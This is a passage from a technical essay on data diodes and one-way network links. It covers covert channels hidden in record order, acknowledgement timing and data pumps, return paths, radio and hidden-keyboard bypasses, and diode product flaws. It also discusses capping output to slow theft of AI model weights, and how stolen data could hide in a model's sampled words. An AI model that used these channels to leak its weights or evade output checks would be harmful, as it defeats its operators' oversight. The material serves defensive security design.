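Jones and Bowersox used a format based on XML, a common way of labelling data. Each record has a labelled precinct, candidate and number of votes. The order of these three items has no meaning in XML, so a program can write them in any of six orders without changing the result. The choice of order can encode log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits per record, so 100 records can carry a 256-bit key. Extra spaces could carry more bits.

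Their solution was a canonical form, in which each record can be written in only one permitted way. Anyone can then check for deviations by hand or with a short program. They considered the existing standard for canonical XML insufficient, partly because it did not regulate spaces outside the labels.

They also sent everything unencrypted, although others had insisted on encryption for election data. An encrypted stream looks random, so an observer cannot tell whether it carries a vote total or a stolen key. Their checksum, a number that reveals transmission errors, is simple enough for a novice to recompute. For each character, the program multiplies the running total by five, adds the character's code and keeps the remainder after dividing by 65,536. Since the data determines the checksum, malware cannot hide anything in it without being caught when someone recomputes it.

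Once the data is in canonical form, an attacker can hide information only in the values themselves. In an election, observers can check those too, because precincts print and post their totals. But nobody outside a power plant knows the true last digit of a temperature, so an attacker could hide data there. The operator could round the readings to whole degrees, which would remove the tenths, but the remaining digits could still hide a little data. Sending only one reading a minute would slow the leak further.

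Complex files offer far more room to hide data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the number of ways to encode hidden data as effectively unlimited, and concludes that checks on complex data can slow a leak but are unlikely to eliminate it. Searching for forbidden words will not stop a deliberate thief. Labels that mark each message as secret or unclassified will not help either if the malware can write the labels. Human reviewers are poor at spotting hidden content without technical help, and they get worse as the volume grows.

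Slowing a leak helps when the secret is large. At one bit a second, a gigabyte of design documents would take over 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take only minutes. An organisation that uses an outward link should therefore keep valuable short secrets off the sending network.

### False readings

An attacker inside the protected network may prefer to deceive the people outside. For example, malware could record a normal day's temperatures and replay them while a machine overheats, so the engineers in the office would think the plant was healthy. They could not query the machine through the diode, but a two-way link would help little if the same malware answered their queries.

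Digital signatures solve part of this problem. If each sensor signs its readings with its own key, malware elsewhere on the network cannot change them without invalidating the signature, and a signed timestamp lets the receiver detect replayed readings. But a compromised sensor can still sign false readings.

Engineers can also compare readings that should agree, such as a pump's power consumption and the flow of water through it. A careless attacker will probably get the relationship wrong. The comparison is less useful against more capable attackers, because one with a good model of the plant could falsify both readings consistently. A separate thermometer with its own outward link is better, because malware on the main network cannot alter what it sends.

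## How acknowledgements and paired links restore two-way communication

The fourth premise is that no other path carries a signal in the blocked direction. Operators sometimes add such a path on purpose, because a sender behind a diode cannot otherwise learn whether a file arrived, when it is safe to delete the original, or whether the receiving computer is switched on. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) explains that acknowledgements are needed to send data reliably to a more secret system but can make the transfer insecure.

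### Doing without a reply

Story and den Besten measured how often transfers fail when the receiver sends nothing back. On Linux, they sent a billion random bits across their $70 diode and compared checksums from the two ends, repeating this 10,000 times for each configuration. Some of the programs add error-correction data that the receiving program can use to rebuild missing packets.

| Program and setting | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
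|---|---|---|
| netcat, which has no protection against loss | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast, no error correction or speed limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, one correction packet per four data packets, 750 megabits per second | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi, default setting (2% error-correction data) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi, 50% error-correction data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, everything sent once, no speed limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
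| pydiode, everything sent twice, no speed limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

The fibre lost almost no data. With a simple test program on Linux, 99.99% of the packet loss occurred because the receiving end read too slowly, sometimes stopping while it wrote data out. At 500 megabits per second, a version that alternated between reading and writing completed only 33% of its transfers, while one with a separate helper for writing completed them all. Story and den Besten could not explain the loss of about one packet in 50 million. Losses came in clusters, so they recommend keeping any repeated data some distance from the original.

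These results show that a well-configured link rarely needs a reply, but not that it never fails. With no failures in 10,000 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), so a site that sends 1,000 files a day might lose one every few days.

Sending extra data does not help if the receiving program has stopped working. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never exited. One UDPcast receiver waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the packet that opens a transfer. The sending computer could not have learned of either problem through the diode. In the laboratory, it could have learned of them through an ordinary network cable that Story and den Besten had connected between the two computers to automate the tests.

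The receiving side can detect many failures by itself. Stevens suggested that the sending side regularly transmit a list of everything it has sent, so that software on the receiving side can find gaps and alert staff there. Jones and Bowersox proposed sending election results in a continuous loop, so a receiver that misses a record gets it on a later round. Repetition works well for a few thousand vote totals but badly for large files that the sender transmits once and then deletes.

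### How an acknowledgement carries a secret

The timing of an acknowledgement can carry information even though the acknowledgement contains no secret text. Suppose a relay stores each incoming message in a buffer, acknowledges it to the sender and then passes it to the receiving side. A hostile program on the receiving side can stop accepting messages until the buffer is full. The relay then has room for a new message only when the program takes an old one, so the program controls when each acknowledgement leaves and can signal 0 with a quick one and 1 with a slow one.

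Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, in *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, built such a relay and estimated that it leaked 33 bits a second. They found that each acknowledgement carried only about a tenth of a bit, partly because TCP often acknowledges several packets at once. They assumed one acknowledgement every 3 milliseconds, which looks too fast, because in the run from which they took that figure, about 270 packets needed 12 seconds, or 44 milliseconds each. That suggests a leak nearer 2 bits a second, which would still reveal a 256-bit key in about two minutes.

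Kang and Moskowitz calculated the most that this kind of channel could carry. Let t be the shortest possible time for an acknowledgement, and suppose that the hostile program can make each one take either t or 2t. Every pattern of delays ends in a short one or a long one, so the number of different patterns that fill a time k is

N(k) = N(k − t) + N(k − 2t)

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits, per interval t. If the program can also use delays of 3t, 4t and so on without limit, the capacity rises to one bit per interval, or 1/t. If t is one millisecond, that is 1,000 bits a second.

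### The data pump

The Naval Research Laboratory's data pump keeps the acknowledgements but blurs their timing. It works like this:

1. The sending computer passes a message to the pump, which stores it in a buffer with room for n messages.
2. The pump delivers stored messages to the receiving computer and deletes each one after the receiving computer acknowledges it.
3. The pump keeps a moving average of how long the receiving computer took over its last m acknowledgements.
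4. Before acknowledging a message to the sending computer, the pump waits for a random time. It sets the average wait so that the sending computer gets acknowledgements at about the pace at which the receiving computer accepts messages.

When no hostile program is present, the fourth step reduces speed only slightly, because the sending computer could not usefully go faster than the receiving one. The step also makes the buffer hard to fill, because a hostile program that stops accepting messages raises the moving average, which slows the sending computer too.

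The random times follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common, long ones are rare, and there is no maximum. Kang and Moskowitz rejected a uniform distribution because it has a maximum. A hostile program could cause a delay longer than that maximum, and its accomplice would know for certain that the delay was deliberate.

They considered three ways to attack the pump:

- The program answers quickly m times to bring the average down, stalls until the buffer fills and then sends one signal. This takes at least (2m + 1)t per signal.
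- After stalling once, the program keeps on signalling. The stall has raised the average, so the signals are slow and noisy, and the leak stays below 1/(mt).
- The program leaves the buffer alone and varies the average itself, which the accomplice tries to infer from the acknowledgements.

Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse the last attack, which they called quite complicated, but they felt that 1/(mt) was still a valid limit. They assumed that the average covers at least as many messages as the buffer holds, which gave them a worst-case capacity of

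C = 1/(nt)

The pump therefore divides the original limit by the size of the buffer. With t at one millisecond and room for 1,000 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits a second to one, which is still fast enough to steal a 256-bit key in minutes. Lowering the limit to one bit a day would require a buffer with room for 86 million messages.

Ogurtsov and colleagues objected that this limit covers only the attacks the pump's inventors considered, and that another strategy or a combination might do better. They pointed out that every acknowledgement leaks some information about the moving average, which is a number with many digits. The calculation also treats each signal as one bit. A program that could choose among many delays might pack several bits into one signal, although the random waits would make similar delays hard to tell apart. The pump's limit is therefore weaker than the diode's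 guarantee, because it is above zero and a cleverer attacker might exceed it.

### A leak with a fixed maximum

Ogurtsov and colleagues designed the Quantized Pump, a version without the second weakness. The half that serves the receiving side sends the other half exactly one bit every T seconds, which makes it accept data from the sender a fixed step faster (1) or slower (0). Nothing else passes from the receiving half to the sending half, so the leak cannot exceed 1/T bits a second, whatever the attacker does. This holds only if the two halves share no processor, memory or other equipment through which one could affect the other.

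The drawback is that the buffer must be larger, because the sending half reacts slowly when the receiving side stops accepting data. For a sender that transmits 100 kilobytes a second, with steps of 10 kilobytes a second and one bit every ten seconds, Ogurtsov and colleagues calculated a maximum of 5.5 megabytes. The buffer grows in proportion to the time between bits, so at one bit an hour it would be about 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory in the 1990s but is easy to provide now.

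A fixed limit on how many bits can come back also holds against attackers of any intelligence, but it guarantees a weaker property. If at most b bits come back, an attacker's chance of guessing a random key grows by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. Suppose the link returns one bit an hour and the owner replaces a 256-bit signing key every day. The attacker learns at most 24 bits about each key before it expires, so the chance of guessing it is at most 2⁻²³², which is still negligible. Daily replacement protects an encryption key less well, because a hostile program can keep a copy of the old key and finish leaking it in eleven days. Its accomplice can then read any messages recorded while the key was in use.

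An organisation that accepts a leak must decide how much information it can tolerate losing. Moskowitz and Kang proposed specifying the length of the message that might leak, the time it would take and how accurately it would arrive. They doubted that practical systems could do much better, and argued that covert channels can never be totally eliminated from many practical systems because reliable operation needs acknowledgements.

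Jones and Bowersox rejected that tradeoff because even the slowest pump would eventually deliver the one bit needed to signal to malware that it is safe to cheat. They also rejected pumps because they contain several microprocessors and memory, which an ordinary election observer could not check.

### People who carry the reply

According to Ogurtsov and colleagues, David Goldschlag suggested pairing an optical diode, which carries the data, with a return device called a capacitor, which confirms each packet at the end of a fixed period. The receiving side cannot change the timing of this confirmation. If the receiving side fails to acknowledge a packet in time, the capacitor shuts down the whole link until a person resets it.

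This almost removes the timing channel, but a hostile program can still send information by choosing when to trigger a shutdown. In a run of a million packets, it can choose which one to leave unacknowledged, which gives it about a million possible messages, or 20 bits. Each reset starts a new run, so 13 shutdowns could carry a 256-bit key. The amount leaked now depends on how soon the person resetting the link becomes suspicious, which should be well before the thirteenth shutdown.

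In Stevens's system, a person carries the list of missing files back for resending. A hostile program on the receiving side can decide what goes on the list by deleting files that arrived safely or by altering the log. Suppose that it reports 10 files out of 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them, so the list can carry

log₂ C(1000, 10) ≈ 78 bits

where C(1000, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 things from 1,000. Four such lists are enough for a 256-bit key. If the program may report as many files as it likes, each file is either on the list or off it, and one list can carry 1,000 bits. The accomplice only has to see which files the sending side transmits again.

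Carrying the list by hand slows this exchange and gives someone a chance to notice it. But if the two programs have agreed on a code in advance, the serial numbers can look random, so the number of missing files is a better clue. Ten missing files in 1,000 is a loss rate of 1%, at least 30 times the rate likely with the reliable configurations in Story and den Besten's tests.

The safest remedy is to give the receiving side less to choose from. If the person may ask only for a whole batch of 1,000 files to be repeated, the request carries one bit instead of 78. If the sending side repeats every batch on a fixed schedule and takes no requests, no bits go back. More reliable software also improves security, because it makes the requests unnecessary.

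Even Jones and Bowersox wanted administrators to confirm that data was arriving on the public side before declaring the system operational. If the administrators respond to a failure by restarting the election computer, an attacker who can interrupt reception on the public side can trigger a restart, which malware on that computer can detect. A written procedure that allows no adjustments during the count would close this return path.

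Portable media can also create a return channel. Jones and Bowersox noted that when election offices export results on a reusable drive, the drive comes back and may bring an infection with it. Using only paper or write-once discs avoids this, but Jones and Bowersox expected many offices to find that too cumbersome and bypass the restriction.

### Two diodes in opposite directions

Two perfect diodes that point in opposite directions make an ordinary two-way connection. A standard fibre link works the same way, with one fibre for each direction. Each diode still satisfies the formula for a perfectly one-way link, because the formula covers only what the sending side observes through that diode.

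An organisation can build a pair of opposite one-way links without realising that together they allow two-way communication. For example, a power plant might send its logs to an outside monitoring company through an outward link, while another department imports software updates through an inward link. An attacker who has broken into both outside computers can hide malware in an update, have it report back through the logs and adapt the next update accordingly. Even before any malware is inside, the logs may reveal which software version the receiver runs, which could let the attacker pick the right payload first instead of guessing among 1,000.

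Voting machines have a similar pair of paths. Jones and Bowersox suggested a diode between each precinct's machines and the modem that reports their results, so that nobody could attack the machines through the modem. But officials also have to load each election's ballot into the machines beforehand by another route. Keeping the machines disconnected during voting prevents outsiders from sending them commands, but it does not remove malware that arrived with the ballot.

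A reversible link that lets updates in for one minute each night gives an attacker one exchange a day. This severely limits an attacker who needs thousands of attempts but only slightly delays one who needs five. At a gigabit per second, the link can also bring in 7.5 gigabytes during that minute.

#### What separate hosts recover

The plant can keep both links without creating a loop if they end on separate networks. Suppose the control network only sends data out, and a separate analysis network only takes data in. The analysis network receives weather forecasts from outside and readings from the control network, each through its own diode. Outsiders can send malware to the analysis network, but the malware can't send data back or reach the control network. The control network's readings may leak, but nobody outside can alter its commands.

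To check a larger design, an engineer can draw every link, including people and portable drives, as an arrow and look for a route that leaves the outside world and returns to it. Such a route may give an outside attacker feedback. Adding one cable from the analysis network to the control network would complete the route, even if that cable were a perfect diode.

A drawback of this arrangement is that the analysis network's conclusions cannot automatically adjust the plant. A person has to read them on one screen and enter a new setting elsewhere, so information returns to the plant through that person.

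#### What content checks recover

Where a return path is unavoidable, hardware can restrict what travels along it. Suppose that engineers outside the plant must be able to choose one of 16 settings for a pump once an hour. A small circuit can accept a four-bit number each hour and discard everything else. The path then carries at most four bits an hour, whoever controls the engineers' computers, and cannot deliver a program of any useful size for months. (A one-kilobyte program would take about 83 days, and only if hostile code on the inside were already there to assemble it.)

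The plant's designers can also choose the 16 settings so that each one is safe. An attacker who takes over the path can then choose a poor setting, but only from that list. The designers still have to consider the order of the commands, because switching between two safe settings every hour might wear out a valve.

### Services that must answer outside questions

Some services cannot work behind a single diode. For example, a company that lets customers use an AI model over the internet has to receive questions and send back answers. An inward link would be enough only if all the users were inside the same protected building, because the model could then read outside documents and reply only to people inside.

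The company's most valuable secret may be the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. Weights take up a lot of space, so limiting outgoing data helps protect them. In May 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced such limits for the systems that hold its weights.

Capping outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights. In a hypothetical example, a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so a copy is one terabyte. The service sends 10 million answers a day, averaging 4 kilobytes each, or 40 gigabytes in total. If the company caps outgoing data at 40 gigabytes a day, a thief who controlled every outgoing byte would need 25 days to steal the weights. The company would notice at once because the service would send no genuine answers. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need almost seven years.

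A smaller service could use a much tighter limit. The diode that Jones and Bowersox built into a mint tin reliably sends at most about 960 bytes a second, which is enough for 20,000 answers a day, but sending a terabyte would take 33 years. An ordinary connection with a speed limit set in software is less secure, because malware that takes over the software can remove the limit. The hardware should also send data on a fixed schedule.

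The cap on bytes holds against any attacker, but a more capable thief might need fewer bytes, either by compressing the weights further or by taking only the part that a rival could not easily reproduce. Short secrets still have to stay off the computers that answer questions, because at 40 gigabytes a day an attacker could send out a 256-bit key in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and a ten-page description of a new training method in less than a second.

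Checking a language model's answers can reduce how much stolen data an attacker could hide in them. The model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, and malware could use those choices to encode the data. If the company generates the random numbers on a separate machine, it can recompute a sample of the answers there and look for words the model should not have picked. Some mismatches are innocent because computers round numbers slightly differently, so a careful attacker can still hide a little data among them.

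Neither measure stops a customer from asking many questions and training a rival model on the answers. The weights stay in the building throughout, and the service sends out only the data it was supposed to send.

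## How hosts, configuration and people open other paths

When an organisation builds a return link on purpose, its engineers can limit what it carries. Other paths are undocumented. An attacker may hide one inside a new computer, a technician may leave one behind after a repair, or a stranger may persuade an employee to open one. If any of these paths carries a signal in the blocked direction, the fourth premise is false, even if the diode works perfectly.

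To get a two-way connection, the attacker needs only a path in the direction the diode blocks. That path must lead out of the protected network if the diode carries data in, or into the network if the diode carries data out.

### A hidden keyboard at a nuclear research centre

The control system of ANSTO's OPAL reactor helps keep the reactor safe, so ANSTO restricts the data that can enter the system. Scientists who use the reactor's neutron beams need readings from the system to correct their calculations, and a gateway with a diode sends them those readings. In its guidance, the International Atomic Energy Agency strongly encourages operators to let no data flow into such systems.

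While building a laboratory copy of the gateway, Gleeson and Donovan set out to demonstrate a credible threat to the control system. They assumed that an attacker had intercepted a new computer on its way to the facility and hidden a small device inside the case. They also assumed that staff trusted the computer, installed it on the protected network and left it permanently logged in.

The device had its own mobile phone connection, and the computer treated it as a keyboard and mouse. Someone outside could send it text messages, which it turned into keystrokes and mouse movements. USB sticks helped to spread Stuxnet, and an organisation can block them, but Gleeson and Donovan point out that almost every organisation allows keyboards. They made the device from parts that ANSTO already owned.

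With this device, an outsider could type commands on a network that the diode was meant to protect from outside input. A keyboard receives almost no information about what appears on the screen, but the keystrokes could install malware that sends its results out through the diode. An attacker who also controlled a computer on the receiving side could read those results and type the next command. Gleeson and Donovan built the inward half of this loop and wrote that an advanced attacker could achieve the whole loop with persistence.

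The paper still calls the diode "provably secure" for its purpose, protecting a single link. The diode did not create the weakness, since the hidden device would work equally well against a computer with no network connection. But it did make the weakness more useful to an attacker, who would need a separate way to get large amounts of data out of a fully isolated network.

The attack would have failed if someone had looked inside the case, if the room had no mobile signal, or if the computer had locked itself when nobody was using it. Locking is the weakest of these precautions, since a patient attacker could wait for an employee to log in and then type while the employee was away from the desk.

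### Radio between the two hosts

Monta Elkins, a researcher at the security company FoxGuard Solutions, used radio to bypass a diode. Archer News' *Trying to break the “unbreakable”* describes his portable model of a nuclear power plant, in which a diode he designed let data flow only from a computer inside the plant to one outside. He assumed that an attacker had already put malware on both computers. The malware made them transmit and receive radio signals, so they could communicate in both directions while the diode continued to work normally. Attackers outside the model could then shut down its cooling fan.

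Archer News asked three makers for their views. Owl Cyber Defense and Waterfall Security Solutions each said that their product was more complex than Elkins's and not vulnerable. Advenica, a Swedish maker, said that it had considered this kind of attack in its design and that users should do the same in their own systems.

Advenica's answer is the most convincing. Complexity does not stop radio waves, and commercial gateways also have a computer at each end. Whether the attack would work on a commercial gateway depends on how far apart the two computers are, how well their cases and rooms block stray signals, and how hard it is to get malware onto both computers. Elkins did not test a commercial product, and Archer News gives no range or data rate for his radio link, so his demonstration shows only that the attack is possible.

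A separate experiment suggests that attackers could pick up such signals from a useful distance. CyberScoop's *How one security researcher used radio signals to hop an air gap* reports that Mikhail Davidov of Duo Labs wrote a script that controlled the radio signals leaking from the graphics processor of an ordinary Dell workstation. He read data from those signals with an antenna 50 feet away, behind a wall. Other machines in a computer room might mask the signal. The method also only gets data out of a computer, so it would be more useful for extracting data from a network with an inward link than for sending commands into a power plant.

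Elkins told Archer News that diodes "can be very useful" in a properly organised network, but that no security device is perfect. He thinks plants still need internal security, whatever device they use at the network boundary.

### An aerial that nobody designed

Engineers can shield a gateway against radio once they know radio is a threat. It is harder to protect against a physical effect that nobody has thought of, and a search can find such an effect even if nobody understands it.

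*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which a computer searched for a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. Layzell had built a board on which electronic switches could connect ten transistors in a huge number of ways. The board had no capacitor, which such circuits normally use for timing. The computer used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best designs, combines them and makes random changes. It set up each candidate on the real board and scored its output.

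Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. But some circuits earned high scores without oscillating steadily. They picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and those signals were stable enough during the two-millisecond measurement to resemble the required oscillation. The circuits used the circuit board's copper tracks, joined to an open switch, as an aerial. Layzell had included the tracks as wiring and the switches to make connections. The search had no information about radio or instruction to look for it.

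Other circuits from the same research depended on nearby equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to earth. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. When the researchers simulated the oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated circuits did not work. Bird and Layzell concluded that an unconstrained search of this kind may exploit any physical characteristic that can influence the circuit.

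For data diodes, this is a reason to be wary of arguments that list the known paths and block each one, because the list contains only the paths the designers thought of. The link has few parts, so a list of its possible emitters and detectors can be fairly complete. But the hosts contain processors, fans, power supplies, indicator lights and metres of copper track, and nobody has a complete list of the ways two such machines in the same rack can affect each other.

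The search algorithm in the experiment also had advantages that malware usually lacks. It could rewire transistors, whereas malware can only run programs on finished hardware. Each attempt took less than a hundredth of a second and produced a score, which an attacker who controls only one side of a diode does not get.

However, an attacker with malware on both sides can use the diode to guide the search. If the link sends data outwards, the program outside tries to affect the machine inside by varying its own power consumption, fan speed or radio emissions. The program inside sends everything its sensors measure out through the diode, so the program outside can see which attempts had an effect. If the link sends data inwards, the program inside makes the attempts, and the one outside watches for effects and sends back advice about what to try next. The attacker could also buy the same gateway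 and search at home, but a trick found on one copy may fail on another. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in one of the oscillators with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%.

This kind of search needs many attempts and careful measurement, and an AI system is suited to both. Nobody appears to have published such a search against a commercial diode, so its success rate is unknown.

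### Connections left after maintenance

Most known failures of isolation needed no new physics. In September 2016, hackers took 235 gigabytes of documents from a South Korean military data centre, the lawmaker Rhee Cheol-hee said in Interaksyon's *North Korea hackers stole South Korea-U.S. plans to wipe out Pyongyang’s leadership* (2017). The armed forces kept their internal network separate from the internet. Rhee blamed "a simple mistake", saying someone had left a connector between the two in place after maintenance. Business Insider quotes him as saying they "should have removed the connector jack immediately".

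According to a *New York Times* report reposted by Proto Thema, investigators said the intruders first used an antivirus server to infect military computers connected to the internet. When maintenance mistakenly linked the closed network to the internet, the malware could spread to the closed network's computers too. The connector therefore did not have to give an attacker a direct route to the secrets, because malware was already on the internet-connected computers.

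The defence ministry attributed the attack to North Korea, which denied it, and would not confirm Rhee's account of what the hackers took. An earlier South Korean case involved a USB device rather than a cable. Army Technology reports that an officer left the device, which held a summary of South Korean and American war plans, plugged into a military computer when switching it from the restricted network to the internet. Neither network is known to have used a diode, but the connector in the later attack would have bypassed one because it joined the two networks at a different point.

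Undeclared connections were once extremely common. In May 2011, Sean McGurk of the US Department of Homeland Security testified that his department had assessed the security of hundreds of private companies and had never found a control network that was separate from the company's business network. He said it found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in some extreme cases (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011).

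McGurk's figures are old, and the companies assessed had volunteered, so they may not have been typical. *Launched*, the industrial security company Dragos' announcement of its 2026 review, reports poor separation between business and industrial networks in 81% of Dragos' assessments, and adequate monitoring of the industrial network in only 46%. Dragos sells products that address these problems, and "poor separation" covers more than forgotten cables. Neither survey singled out sites with diodes, which presumably take more care than average.

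Even a careful search can miss a connection. Suppose an inspector has a 90% chance of finding each undeclared connection, and a site has McGurk's average of 11. The chance of finding them all is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. More than two thirds of such inspections would miss at least one connection, which is enough for an attacker to bypass the one-way link.

#### Modems inside the equipment

Some equipment comes with its own outside connections. An older article in Control Global criticizes makers of field controllers and monitoring equipment for still building in dial-up and wireless modems, Bluetooth and direct internet connections, including in equipment for nuclear plants. It attributes this to customers not asking for security. Such a modem lets a supplier diagnose faults remotely. Behind an outward diode, it also gives an outsider a way in, and the plant's owner may not know it is there.

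#### Why diodes tempt people to add a cable

The temporary two-way cables that OPSWAT warns about are usually connected "just to troubleshoot", and a diode probably makes them more tempting. An engineer can troubleshoot an ordinary link by querying the far end from the near one. If a diode fails, the sending side receives no sign of the failure, so the engineer has to walk to the other end or connect a two-way cable.

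Default switch settings give people another reason to connect a return path. Gleeson and Donovan had to turn off speed negotiation on their network switches, as well as a safety feature that shuts down one-way links because they are faults on an ordinary network. If a technician later replaces a switch and forgets to turn off either one, the diode stops working. The quickest way to restore it is to plug in the missing return fibre, which will look like a repair to the technician.

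The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns about attacks on the systems that support a gateway, such as logging, monitoring, timekeeping and staff accounts. If the hosts on both sides get the time from the same server, or send their logs to the same monitoring computer over ordinary cables, an attacker who takes over that shared machine can pass messages between the sides.

Misconfigured isolation also let AI models reach real organisations during security evaluations in 2026, though none of those incidents was a diode failure.

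### Flaws in products sold as diodes

The proxy hosts run ordinary software, and researchers find the usual kinds of flaws in it. On 29 May 2026, the industrial security company Nozomi Networks published a group of flaws in Waterfall's WF-500, a one-way gateway. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-41275*, Nozomi coordinated the disclosure with Waterfall.

Two of the most serious flaws are in the web console that administrators use to manage the device. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-41270* describes a flaw that lets an attacker who can reach the console run commands on the host without logging in. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-41273* describes one that lets an attacker skip the login and act as an authorised user. Both flaws have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and affect the sending and receiving hosts. NIST's *CVE-2025-41279* and NIST's *CVE-2025-41266* describe similar flaws in a separate administration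 page, but an attacker must log in to exploit them.

None of these flaws makes light travel backwards through the link. They matter because administrators need to manage both hosts, and it is convenient to do so from one desk. Suppose a plant connects the management ports of both hosts to the same small network:

1. An attacker on the office network takes over the receiving host through a flaw in its console.
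2. From there, the attacker reaches the management network, which the host is also connected to.
3. The sending host runs the same console with the same flaw, so the same attack works again.
4. The attacker is now inside the protected network, and the diode has carried nothing in the blocked direction.

Separate management networks would prevent this. Halo Security's *Waterfall WF-500 Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* notes that operators should keep these devices behind several internal controls and do not normally expose them to the internet, which makes the flaws harder to reach. Exploit Intel's record for the command flaw lists no known attacks that use it.

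NIST's *CVE-2025-41281* (2026) describes a flaw that an attacker can exploit by sending data across the link in the permitted direction. If the gateway has a connector for MySQL, a common database program, an attacker on the sending host can run code on the receiving host. On a link into the protected network, that code would run at the network's edge.

This contradicts the broad claim in Owl Cyber Defense's *One-Way Data Flow, Secured by Design* that data diodes cannot be "used as a threat vector into a network". Owl's argument holds for an attacker on the receiving side, who cannot get through the link even with a stolen password, but it does not cover an attacker on the sending side or a password that opens a management page.

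Other makers have published similar warnings. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-6445* describes a flaw in DataFlowX's DataDiodeX, in versions from 3.0.0 up to 3.1.7, that lets an attacker request files outside the folder the software should have been limited to. Arbit lists two advisories for its diode. One covers Log4Shell, a flaw that affected much software worldwide in 2021. The other covers services on the host that feeds the link, and Arbit told customers to disable those services until they could install an update. NCC Group, which also offers a diode, has a page for reporting software flaws.

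A maker that publishes advisories may be at least as secure as one that does not, since someone has to look for flaws before anyone can publish them. But a certificate may not cover the software where flaws are found. OPSWAT (2024) places the web interface, configuration database and connectors of its NetWall diode outside the laboratory's evaluation. Nozomi found Waterfall's flaws in the same kinds of component. AI systems that are good at finding software flaws will presumably find more.

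### Insiders and persuasion

People can carry information past any diode. A 256-bit key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so an employee can copy it onto paper in a couple of minutes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of threats includes malicious insiders, deceived insiders, and administrators who make mistakes. Installers should be on it too, because they know where the cables run and can open a cabinet without arousing suspicion.

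An attacker who cannot get through the link may try to talk to the staff instead. An outward diode blocks incoming messages, but employees still have telephones and private email. There is now some experimental evidence on how well AI systems can persuade people.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers came from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. In the three experiments on political attitudes, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

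The AI systems moved opinions about 13 points further than the control conversations did, and they beat every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

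The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Measured within each experiment, this coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. No individual debater, canvasser or online worker clearly did better than the AI.

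Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

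A fourth experiment used real money to test whether the AI could change people's actions as well as their opinions. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity gave 6.6 pence more.

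The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

These experiments do not show how often an AI could persuade a trained operator to plug in a cable, because none of them asked anyone to break a security rule. Giving away a few pence costs little, but an employee who connects a stranger's device to a reactor network risks their career and possibly prison. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that results may differ when the stakes are higher and for people who would not choose to take part.

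The fading of the persuasive effect in the study does little to protect a diode, because an employee who is persuaded to plug in a cable does the damage immediately. The limit on speed helps the defender more. An attacker posing as a colleague would have to write at human speed, and at that speed the AI was only as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater. But one program can hold thousands of such conversations at once, and the attacker needs only one success. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one did so would be 87%.

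Locks and rules can change those odds. If opening the gateway's cabinet takes two named people, and each independently has a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that both do is one in 10,000. Colleagues influence each other, so the true figure would be higher. The rule protects only the cabinet, so the owner also has to disable unused ports on the rest of the protected network.

### What one perfect link is worth

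A made-up example shows how these paths combine. Suppose an attacker has four independent ways to breach a network within a year. The chance of success is 20% through the link, 10% through the hosts, 10% through a configuration mistake and 5% through people. The network stays safe only if all four fail:

P(breach) = 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 38%

A perfect diode reduces the link's 20% to zero, which lowers the total to 23%. If a more capable attacker doubles the chance of success on each of the other three paths, the total rises to 42%, higher than before the owner installed the diode.

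| | Link | Hosts | Configuration | People | Chance of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary link | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 38% |
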